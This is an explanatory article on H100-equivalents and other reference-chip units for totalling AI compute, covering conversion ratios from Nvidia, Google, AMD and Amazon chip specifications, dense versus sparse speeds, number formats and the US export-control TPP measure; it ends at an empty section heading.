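# H100-Equivalents and Other Reference-Chip Units for AI Compute

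## What a reference-chip unit measures

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that first shipped in late 2022. Analysts use it to add up the computing power, or compute, of a company or country that has artificial-intelligence (AI) chips of different makes and ages. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) supply most of the world's AI compute, but Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon has its Trainium chips, and AMD and Huawei also sell AI chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both TPUs and Trainium chips.

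A plain count of chips is a poor measure of AI compute because it counts every chip equally, however much the chips differ. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, describes Google's TPU v5e as a small, cost-optimized chip and estimates that Google pays about $2,700 for each one. Its estimate for a GB300, from Nvidia's much newer Blackwell generation, is $38,000 to $49,000.

Counting chips also distorts the picture of the whole market. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the five biggest designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips by the last quarter of 2025. About half were Nvidia's, but they accounted for more than 66% of the computing capacity. The gap is wider for two of Nvidia's models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, about a sixth of the 20 million chips, and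 attributes to them roughly 40% of the world's supply by arithmetic speed.

### The general formula

To build a reference-chip unit, the analyst picks a reference chip and a score, meaning some measure on which every chip in the fleet has a value. A chip's conversion ratio is its score divided by the reference chip's score. The fleet total is then

fleet total = Σ (nᵢ × rᵢ), where rᵢ = sᵢ / s_ref

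Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, rᵢ their conversion ratio, sᵢ their score and s_ref the score of the reference chip. For example, the A100, which Nvidia sold before the H100, can perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion. The ratio is 624 / 1,979, or 0.315, so a thousand A100s count as 315 H100e.

Conversion methods differ only in the score they use, which may be peak arithmetic speed, that speed weighted by the bit length of the numbers, speed on a real training job, capacity to run finished models, or price. The choice of reference chip matters much less. Changing it multiplies all totals by one constant, because the same s_ref divides every term, and leaves shares, rankings and growth rates unchanged. Changing the score can alter all of them. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that world capacity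 grew 2.6× by 8-bit arithmetic speed and 4.6× by a score for running AI agents over the same year.

### A worked fleet

Suppose a company owns 20,000 H100s, 10,000 of Google's TPU v7 and 30,000 of Amazon's Trainium2, and chips are scored by peak 8-bit speed. The H100 has a ratio of 1 by definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the TPU v7 at about 2.3 times the H100's speed, or roughly 4,550 trillion operations per second, and Trainium2 at about 66% of it, or roughly 1,300 trillion.

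| Chip | Number | Conversion ratio | H100e | Share of chips | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20,000 | 1.00 | 20,000 | 33% | 32% |
| TPU v7 | 10,000 | 2.30 | 23,000 | 17% | 37% |
| Trainium2 | 30,000 | 0.66 | 19,800 | 50% | 32% |
| Total | 60,000 | | 62,800 | 100% | 100% |

The total is close to the raw chip count only because of this particular mix of chips. If the company replaced its Trainium2s one for one with TPU v7s, it would still own 60,000 chips, but the total would rise to 112,000 H100e. In the actual fleet, Trainium2 makes up half of the chips but under a third of the capacity, while the TPU v7 contributes the most capacity despite being the least common chip. With the TPU v7 as the reference chip, the same fleet comes to about 27,300 TPU v7-equivalents, and the last column of the table does not change.

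Chips lose some of their combined capacity when they work on a single job, but a total in H100e adds their capacities as if nothing were lost. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the example of ten GPUs that each perform 10 trillion operations per second. Together they deliver less than 100 trillion, because the chips have to exchange data and no workload divides perfectly. The company's 62,800 H100e is therefore a sum over separate chips and doesn't predict how fast the company could train one model on all of them.

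### The hardware behind the scores

AI chips mostly multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one operation, and a chip's peak throughput is the most operations per second that its specification allows. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and one teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) treats peak throughput as an upper bound on real performance and a standard basis for comparing chips.

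Peak throughput depends on the number format, so a quoted speed means little without its format. The format determines how many bits represent each number and whether the number is an integer or a floating-point number, which has a movable decimal point and so covers a wider range. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, whether floating-point (FP8) or integer (INT8). Developers have learned to work with less precise numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

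NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the figure above. A footnote explains that the listed speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity means that a matrix contains many zeros, in a pattern that lets the hardware skip them. The listed speed counts the skipped operations, while the dense speed does not. An analyst who divided the A100's dense speed by the H100's sparse speed would get a ratio of 0.16 instead of 0.315, and would undercount the A100s' share of a fleet's H100-equivalents by half.

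Arithmetic units also need data to work on. Memory capacity is the amount of data a chip's memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is the amount that can move between that memory and the arithmetic units per second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. To keep its 8-bit units fully busy, it must perform about 590 operations for every byte it fetches. Many workloads perform fewer, which leaves the units idle part of the time. The shortage has been getting worse. Among the chips Epoch AI studied, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years from 2010 to 2023, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every four.

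The number of H100s an Nvidia H200 counts as depends on which specification is compared. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists it at 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes per second. An H200 counts as about one H100 by arithmetic speed, 1.43 by memory bandwidth, and 1.76 by memory capacity.

Large models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, or the memory of 13 H100s. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, so the links between them matter. An interconnect group is a set of chips joined by the fastest links. Nvidia's standard H100 server joins eight chips at 900 GB per second each, seven times the speed of the ordinary connection inside a server. The GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized machine,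 joins 72. Data travels between groups over slower networks.

The size of the group can affect performance more than the speed of each chip. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports a benchmark in which Blackwell machines reached up to 100 times the performance of an H100 baseline, and attributes this mainly to the 72-chip group. That figure is a best case, but arithmetic speed alone gives a far smaller advantage. The B200's 4-bit speed of 9,000 trillion operations per second is about 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, and even that comparison favors Blackwell.

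Utilization is the share of peak throughput that a real workload achieves. For training, Epoch AI gave a range of 20% to 70% in 2023, depending on model size and how developers split the model across chips. Utilization also depends on software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, might not make full use of AMD's chips or even of Blackwell. Utilization distorts a conversion ratio only when it differs between chip types. If every chip type in a fleet runs at 40% of its peak, the 40% cancels out of the division. If the TPU v7s in the invented fleet ran at 50% and the H100s at 40%, each TPU v7 would do the work of about 2.9 H100s, so the peak-based ratio of 2.3 would be too low.

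The importance of each of these properties depends on the task. Training, which sets a model's parameters by passing large amounts of data through it, relies heavily on arithmetic. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce output, and in a language model it has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which also takes mostly arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step requires reading the parameters from memory again, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

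Some operators now assign the two phases to separate sets of GPUs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this raises utilization without changing peak speed or bandwidth, so the same chips can have very different capabilities in two configurations. Ratios based on single-chip specifications cannot capture this difference.

### Capacity and work done

H100e measures capacity, the rate at which a stock of chips could work. Analysts state the amount of work the chips have done in H100-hours (one H100 running for one hour) or as a total number of operations. The notation is easy to confuse because FLOP stands for a quantity of operations and FLOP/s for a speed. An older unit, the petaflop/s-day, is also a quantity, although it looks like a speed. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

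At peak, the invented fleet's 62,800 H100e perform 1.24 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Suppose the company trains a model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilization with no further losses. The run takes about 116 days and uses 175 million H100-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed, it would take about 233 days. The fleet's capacity is 62,800 H100e in both cases, and would be the same if the chips were idle.

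One company often owns the AI chips that another uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* applies H100e to the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference, and distinguishes this from the compute they own. The same chips can therefore appear in both a cloud company's holdings and its customers' usage, and adding the two figures would count those chips twice.

### Why the H100

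Epoch AI, which bases its H100e figures on dense 8-bit speed, gives two reasons for its choice of unit. A reference chip is easier to grasp than a number of operations per second, and the H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* illustrates the first reason. It puts the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100e, which is about 3 × 10²² operations per second, a number few readers could relate to anything familiar.

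Sales figures support the second reason. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 brought in about 80% of Nvidia's AI-chip revenue in 2023 and 2024, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China through October 2025. Both reasons are about familiarity, and neither makes the H100 technically better suited than another chip to be a yardstick. Newer units have moved to other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), for example, uses the GB300 as the reference for its inference index.

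Company executives were using the H100 this way by early 2024. That January, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote on Instagram that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* quotes him as putting the whole fleet at "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs". SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes him as saying "around 600,000". Meta (2024) repeated the plan in March, with "nearly 600,000". All three figures are targets for the end of 2024, not what Meta already owned.

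About 250,000 H100e of that target had to come from chips other than the H100. None of these statements gives a conversion ratio. Tom's Hardware notes that Meta was also buying AMD's competing MI300. Meta would need about 250,000 other chips if each matched an H100, or about 790,000 if they were all A100s, at the 8-bit ratio of 0.315.

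## Converting by peak arithmetic speed

Epoch AI scores each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. It divides the chip's highest specified rate of dense 8-bit operations, in either FP8 or INT8, by the H100's 1,979 trillion per second, then multiplies by the number of chips to get the total in H100e. A million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e, and Epoch AI counts about 1.5 Trainium2s as one. By that ratio, the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon reported in February 2026 equal roughly 920,000 H100e.

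The division is simple, but finding the right number to divide can take some work. NVIDIA publishes the speed of the GB200 for a whole rack of 72 GPUs, at 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 (one petaFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations per second). The conversion then has four steps:

1. Divide by the 72 GPUs in the rack, which gives 10,000 trillion operations per second for each.
2. Halve that, because the listed speed assumes sparsity. The dense speed is 5,000 trillion.
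3. Divide by the H100's 1,979 trillion, for a ratio of 2.53.
4. Multiply by the number of chips. Ten thousand GB200s count as about 25,300 H100e.

An analyst who skips the second step gets a ratio of 5.05.

### Ratios for US-designed chips

The table below applies the rule to the main chips from US companies. The rates for the H100, GB200 and GB300 come from Nvidia's specifications. Those for four generations of TPU come from Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, *TPU v5e*, *TPU v6e* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the last of which covers the v7 under its product name. The AMD rates come from SemiAnalysis, and those for the A100 and Trainium2 come from Epoch AI.

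| Chip | 8-bit format | Peak dense rate (trillion operations per second) | Conversion ratio (H100e per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | INT8 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | FP8 or INT8 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | FP8 or INT8 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | FP8 or INT8 | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia GB300 | FP8 | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| AMD MI300X | FP8 | 2,615 | 1.32 |
| AMD MI355X | FP8 | about 5,030 | 2.54 |
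| Google TPU v4 | INT8 | 275 | 0.14 |
| Google TPU v5e | INT8 | 393 | 0.20 |
| Google TPU v5p | INT8 | 918 | 0.46 |
| Google TPU v6e | INT8 | 1,836 | 0.93 |
| Google TPU v7 | FP8 | 4,614 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | FP8 | about 1,300 | 0.66 |

The table's rate for the MI355X is half the chip's 4-bit speed of 10,066 trillion operations per second, which assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed. Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia2 chips each have about 30% of Trainium2's peak speed, or roughly 0.2 H100e. Intel's Gaudi3 has roughly the same peak speed as the H100.

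The newest chips are harder to convert because their makers now advertise 4-bit (FP4) speeds. Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give peaks of 12.6 and 10.1 petaFLOP/s in FP4. They also write that FP4 doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix unit, which implies an 8-bit speed of about 6.3 petaFLOP/s, or 3.2 times the H100's. Halving the 8i's speed in the same way would give a ratio of about 2.6. Google has since added two more models, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists all four as "coming soon", so the v7 is still the newest TPU in general use.

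Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* puts Nvidia's Rubin R200, from the generation after Blackwell, at 35 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for training, and AMD's MI455X at 40. Halving those figures to estimate FP8 speed gives ratios of about 8.8 and 10.1. These ratios are provisional because a chip's FP8 speed isn't always half its FP4 speed. The GB300, for example, performs 15 dense petaFLOP/s in FP4 but only 5 in FP8, so halving its FP4 speed would give 3.8 H100e instead of 2.53, which is about 50% too high.

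### Dense or sparse speed

The ratio of an A100's speed to an H100's is the same whether both speeds are dense or both are sparse, because Nvidia's sparse speeds are double its dense ones for both chips. In comparisons between manufacturers, the factor of two often does not cancel. Google lists a single 8-bit integer or floating-point rate for each TPU, with no higher rate for sparsity. Dividing the TPU v7's 4,614 trillion operations per second by the H100's listed sparse speed of 3,958 trillion gives a ratio of 1.17, instead of 2.33 with the dense speed, and would halve a Google fleet's H100e.

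Dense speed is also closer to ordinary use, because a model without the required pattern of zeros runs at the dense speed.

Nvidia's own pages conflict on whether the GB300's listed FP8 speed assumes sparsity. The GB300 rack is listed at 720 petaFLOP/s, the same as the GB200 rack. In its specifications for the DGX GB300, the version it sells as a complete system, Nvidia labels that figure "without sparsity", which is almost certainly a mistake. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* explains that 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged from the GB200 and that the upgrade is in 4-bit speed and memory. Using the figure as labeled would make each GB300 worth 5.05 H100e.

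The press has also confused dense and sparse speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists FP8 speeds of 4.5 petaFLOP/s (dense) for the B200 and 10 petaFLOP/s (sparse) for the B300. A reader would conclude that 8-bit speed more than doubled, when it is nearly the same on both chips.

A rough check shows that Epoch AI's published totals must use the dense speed. At 2.53 H100e each, the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s in its count for the end of 2025 come to 8.6 million H100e. That is 43% of the roughly 20 million H100e it estimates for all the chips it covers, close to the 40% share mentioned earlier. At 5.05 each, they would come to 17.2 million, leaving less than 3 million for all other chips, although Nvidia alone had sold 4 million H100s and H200s.

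The ratio matters a lot because the GB300 and its standalone version, the B300, sell in such large numbers. When Epoch AI launched its sales data, it found that the B300 already made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling. Doubling the ratio for 1.5 million GB300s would add 3.8 million H100e to the world total, more than four times the capacity of all Amazon's Trainium2s.

### Integer or floating point

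The rule uses whichever 8-bit format is faster, and for several chips the two speeds differ greatly. Nvidia cut most of the integer hardware from the GB300. It lists 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 for the whole rack but only 24 petaOP/s in INT8, or about 333 trillion operations per second for each chip. By INT8 alone, a GB300 would count as at most 0.17 H100e, about half an A100. The GB200, which Nvidia released earlier and sells for less, would still count as 2.53 H100e.

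Older TPUs have the opposite imbalance. According to Google's documentation, the v6e performs 918 trillion operations per second in FP8, the same as in BF16, Google's 16-bit floating-point format, and 1,836 trillion in INT8. According to xpu.pub, the v7 is the first TPU to support FP8, which would explain why earlier models gain no speed from it. A v6e would count as 0.46 H100e instead of 0.93 if scored by FP8 alone.

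The choice also changes how fast Google's hardware appears to improve. From the v6e to the v7, speed rises fivefold in FP8 but only 2.5-fold when each chip uses its faster 8-bit format. Much of the fivefold gain comes from the v7's new ability to run FP8 at full speed.

The TPU v5p's INT8 speed is easy to miss because Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* gives only the BF16 and FP8 speeds, both 459 trillion operations per second. CDOTrends' *Google Launches TPU v5p AI Chip* reported 918 trillion in INT8 when the chip came out. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* gives 8.22 exaFLOP/s in INT8 for a pod of 8,960 chips, or about 917 trillion per chip. These two figures agree, so the ratio to the H100 is 0.46. Using the speed on Google's current page would give 0.23.

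Taking the faster format is a sensible way to compare chips that favor different kinds of arithmetic, but it assumes that developers can use either kind equally well. Integer formats are harder to use in training because they have a narrower range. There is some evidence that developers use them on TPUs. In a customer statement in Google's launch announcement, *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer), a Salesforce researcher described plans to use the v5p's INT8 support to speed up the company's models. The statement covers only one customer's plans and gives no measured gain.

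The ratio overstates the value of a v6e when its owner has to use 16-bit arithmetic while H100 owners train in FP8. The v6e then performs up to 918 trillion operations per second and the H100 up to 1,979 trillion, so the v6e is worth 0.46 H100e. If both train in 16 bits, the ratio returns to 0.93. The same reasoning applies to the A100, whose 8-bit speed is also available only for integers.

### 8-bit or 16-bit

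Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it believes that developers now widely use 8-bit formats to run models and that the major AI laboratories also train in them. Its earlier H100e figures used 16-bit speed, and its *Chip performance per dollar* instead multiplies speed by the number of bits. Epoch AI argues that the choice usually makes no difference, because a chip's peak speed tends to rise in proportion as the number of bits falls. If every chip doubles its speed when the number of bits halves, the ratio between any two chips stays the same.

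Published specifications allow a direct test. The speeds below are dense, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Ratio at 16 bits | Ratio at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| TPU v5e | 197 | 393 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 918 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
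| TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The claim holds for every chip here except the TPU v4. Google rates the v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in "bf16 or int8", so it runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while the H100 runs twice as fast. A hundred thousand v4s therefore count as 27,800 H100e at 16 bits but 13,900 at 8 bits. Some Chinese chips also depart from the pattern, though their specifications are less certain.

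This exception can reverse a comparison between two generations. Suppose Google had replaced 100,000 v4s with the same number of v5es, which took over production in 2023. Measured at 8 bits, the fleet would have grown by 43%, from 13,900 to 19,900 H100e. At 16 bits it would have shrunk by 28%, from 27,800 to 19,900, because the v4s count as twice as many H100e at 16 bits as at 8, while the v5es count the same at both.

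Both figures for the v4 are valid, each for a different kind of work. A v5p is worth 1.7 v4s at 16 bits and 3.3 at 8 bits, and the training speedups Google reports fall between these ratios. Vahdat and Lohmeyer report that the v5p trains a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) 2.8 times as fast as the v4. In the same announcement, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI research, reports a speedup of about two times on the company's own language-model training. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they also reflect the v5p's better memory and links, so they cannot show which number format gives the more accurate ratio.

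The exception has little effect on current world totals. Epoch AI estimates that v4 production ended in 2023, and Google has since bought large numbers of much faster chips. The exception has a larger effect on estimates of how quickly Google's computing capacity grew from 2022 to 2024, because undervaluing the starting fleet makes the later growth look faster.

### Variants of the same chip

Manufacturers sell several versions of a chip under almost the same name, and the H100 is an example. Epoch AI's rule uses the speed of the H100 SXM, 1,979 trillion operations per second. This version goes into NVIDIA's standard eight-chip servers. NVIDIA lists the H100 NVL, which plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, at 3,341 trillion operations per second with sparsity, against 3,958 trillion for the SXM, so an H100 NVL counts as 0.84 H100e. In another datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100 PCIe,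 a lower-power card, at 80% of the SXM's speed, so 10,000 of these cards count as 8,000 H100e.

For Blackwell, the main choice is between the specifications of the standalone B200 and those of the GB200, which pairs two of the same GPUs with one general-purpose processor. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB200 about 10% faster. The standalone B200's 4,500 trillion dense operations per second give a ratio of 2.27 to the H100, compared with 2.53 for each GPU in a GB200. Epoch AI applies the GB200's specifications to all B200s, and the GB300's to all B300s, because most customers buy them in 72-chip racks. It also counts the less powerful B100 as a B200, assuming that Nvidia sold few B100s.

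The resulting error is probably small. If a fifth of the B200s were standalone chips, the average ratio would fall by only about 2%. Part of that error would also cancel out, because Epoch AI works out the number of Nvidia chips from revenue. Standalone chips cost less, so the same revenue would have bought more of them.

A far larger error can come from how one chip is defined. Each Blackwell GPU package contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold its circuits. Jensen Huang announced in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each die as a GPU. Epoch AI converts his figure to 3 million packages. The ratio of 2.53 applies to a package, so multiplying it by 6 million would give 15.2 million H100e, twice the correct amount.

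The same mistake is easy to make with the TPU v7, which also consists of two pieces of silicon. Google Cloud notes that JAX, a programming framework common on TPUs, presents each chip as two devices, so a virtual machine with four v7s shows eight. An engineer who counted devices in software and applied the published per-chip ratio of 2.33 would overstate the fleet's H100-equivalents by a factor of two.

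### What peak speed leaves out

The H200 is the simplest example of a chip with improvements that the method misses. Its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, but the method does not count memory, so the H200 counts as exactly one H100e. Buyers pay more for the extra memory. Epoch AI calculates that it adds about $1,000 to the cost of making the chip, which would imply a price increase of about $4,000 at Nvidia's usual margin.

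Treating the H100 and H200 as equal has a practical benefit, because Nvidia has never published separate sales figures for them. Under Epoch AI's rule, any mix of 4 million H100s and H200s counts as 4 million H100e. If chips were converted by memory bandwidth instead, the total would be 4 million if all were H100s, 4.9 million if half were H200s, and 5.7 million if all were H200s.

Other mid-generation updates also tend to add memory without changing a chip's H100e value. AMD's MI325X has 256 GB of memory and 6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 192 GB and 5.3 terabytes per second for the MI300X, but both count as 1.32 H100e. The GB300 has about 90 GB more usable memory than the GB200, as well as faster 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that it costs 10% to 20% more, but its H100e value is the same.

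The method can also favor a chip, because it ignores memory and bandwidth. A TPU v6e counts as 0.93 H100e, but it has 32 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB, and about half the bandwidth. About 108,000 v6es count as 100,000 H100e and have 3.4 million GB of memory in total. 100,000 H100s have 8 million GB, and the same number of H200s, which also count as 100,000 H100e, have 14.1 million GB.

Dividing a chip's bandwidth by its conversion ratio shows how much memory bandwidth stands behind each H100e.

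| Chip | Conversion ratio | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Bandwidth per H100e (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 1.64 | 1.8 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 8.00 | 3.2 |
| TPU v7 | 2.33 | 7.38 | 3.2 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 3.4 |
| MI300X | 1.32 | 5.30 | 4.0 |
| MI325X | 1.32 | 6.00 | 4.5 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 4.80 | 4.8 |
| TPU v5p | 0.46 | 2.77 | 6.0 |

One H100e of TPU v5p has more than three times the memory bandwidth of one H100e of TPU v6e. The two should perform similarly on INT8 work limited by arithmetic speed, but the v5p has a large advantage when a model generates text and memory bandwidth limits its speed. Epoch AI describes the v5p as a training chip and the v6e as a cost-optimized one.

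The table also supports the method in some cases. The H100, GB200 and TPU v7 all have between 3.2 and 3.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per H100e. Measured by bandwidth, a GB200 would count as 2.4 H100s instead of 2.5, and a TPU v7 as 2.2 instead of 2.3. Peak speed and memory bandwidth therefore give nearly the same total for a fleet made up mainly of these chips. The totals differ widely only when a fleet contains many older TPUs, chips with upgraded memory such as the H200, or AMD chips.

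Links between chips also affect real performance, but the ratio doesn't reflect them. The 72-chip group accounts for most of Blackwell's advantage in the benchmark results described earlier, yet the GB200's ratio is higher than the standalone B200's only because its arithmetic rating is higher. The ratio also doesn't reflect whether a developer's software can keep a given chip busy.

### The case for peak speed

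Epoch AI acknowledges that H100e is an "imperfect proxy" that relies on specifications, and that real performance can differ from them. It still considers operations per second the most useful single measure, because AI chips exist to perform operations. This argument is incomplete. Buyers pay more for an H200 than for an H100, even though its peak speed is no higher, because its extra memory lets them get closer to that peak.

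A better reason to use peak speed is that it is available for almost every chip, including those that outsiders cannot buy or test. Epoch AI fills its database of more than 180 AI chips mainly from datasheets, and even so, many entries are blank. A comparable collection of measured speeds could not cover a decade of chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

A peak-based ratio also stays the same when software improves. SemiAnalysis reruns its inference benchmarks daily because new software keeps changing the results. If H100e followed those benchmarks, a company's total could rise overnight without any new chips. That would be reasonable for a measure of what the fleet can currently do, but it would make it hard to tell how much hardware the company had bought.

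Uncertainty about sales often adds more error than the conversion ratio does. Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates a 90% confidence interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The 10% gap between a B200 and a GB200 is small by comparison. The H200's 43% advantage in bandwidth is nearly as large as the sales uncertainty, and a mistake about sparsity or dies is larger, at a factor of two.

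## Weighting by number format: the export-control measure

US export controls score an AI chip by its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, calls this score total processing performance (TPP). TPP gives most chips the same ratio to the H100 as 8-bit speed does, with the GB300 as the main exception.

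The legal definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count each step as two operations on datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the datasheet speed. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The speed must be the highest the manufacturer claims for dense matrices, even if no real workload reaches it. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

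The H100 gets the same score in both of its main formats:

- At 16 bits, 989.5 trillion operations per second × 16 = 15,832.
- At 8 bits, 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 = 15,832.

Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,832 converts it into H100e. The table compares the result with the 8-bit ratio.

| Chip | Format with the highest TPP | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100e by TPP | H100e by 8-bit speed |
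|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 or 16 bits | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| TPU v4 | 16 bits | 275 | 4,400 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| H100, H200 | 8 or 16 bits | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MI300X | 8 bits | 2,615 | 20,920 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| TPU v7 | 8 or 16 bits | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| GB200 | 4, 8 or 16 bits | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | 4 bits | 15,000 | 60,000 | 3.79 | 2.53 |

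The two methods give different results only when a chip's speed does not double each time the number of bits halves. The TPU v4's speed does not double from 16 bits to 8, so TPP uses its 16-bit speed. The GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which makes its TPP 50% higher than the GB200's. The world had 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, and measuring them by TPP instead of 8-bit speed would add 1.9 million H100e, or almost a tenth of the world total.

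### The value of a 4-bit operation

TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. This is exactly right for a job that needs twice as many operations in 4 bits to reach the same result. A 4-bit operation should count as a full 8-bit one if the job needs no more operations in 4 bits than in 8, and as zero if 4-bit precision is too low for the model to work.

Most real workloads mix formats. Suppose arithmetic alone limits the speed, a share f of the operations can run in 4 bits without loss, and the rest need 8 bits. The GB300 then performs 1 / (f/15,000 + (1 − f)/5,000) trillion operations per second. The GB200's formula is the same, but with 10,000 in place of 15,000. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it runs all the operations at 1,979 trillion per second.

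| Share of operations in 4 bits | GB200 (H100e) | GB300 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Half | 3.37 | 3.79 |
| All | 5.05 | 7.58 |
| TPP ratio, for comparison | 2.53 | 3.79 |

No single share of 4-bit operations makes both TPP ratios correct, because the GB300's ratio fits a workload that runs half its operations in 4 bits and the GB200's fits one that runs none. A chip's 4-bit speed raises its TPP only if it is more than twice its 8-bit speed, so the GB200's 4-bit units add nothing to its score. The GB300's TPP is also 50% higher than the GB200's, but the GB300 is 50% faster only when every operation runs in 4 bits. When half of them do, it is 12.5% faster.

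At the end of 2025, the evidence suggested that FP4's share of training was near zero. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, knew of no flagship model trained in FP4 when it published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Even 8-bit training was still in early adoption, and research from a year earlier had found the best trade-off between speed and accuracy at 7 to 8 bits. Nvidia had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own 4-bit format without much loss of quality, but a model that size is small by frontier standards. Industry experts told the institute that nobody was yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train large models.

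For inference, the benefit of 4-bit formats is more mixed. Developers already store some models' parameters in 4 bits, which halves the data a chip must read for each token. This doesn't raise Blackwell's ratio, because Hopper chips can also read 4-bit parameters and do the arithmetic in 8 bits. The GB300 has an advantage in processing prompts, where arithmetic is usually the limit, but only if both numbers in each multiplication have 4 bits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS multiplies 4-bit parameters by longer numbers, so Blackwell has to run it on its slower units.

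Use of 4-bit training has since grown. Nvidia said in December 2025 that the two larger models in its Nemotron 3 family use its 4-bit training format. Google's new training chip, the TPU 8t, doubles its speed in FP4; the institute had noted that Google's earlier chips did not support 4-bit training. A ratio of 2.53 for the GB300 is therefore more likely to be too low now than it was in 2025. The size of any error depends on the share of operations that large developers run in 4 bits, which they do not publish.

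### What a legal unit needs

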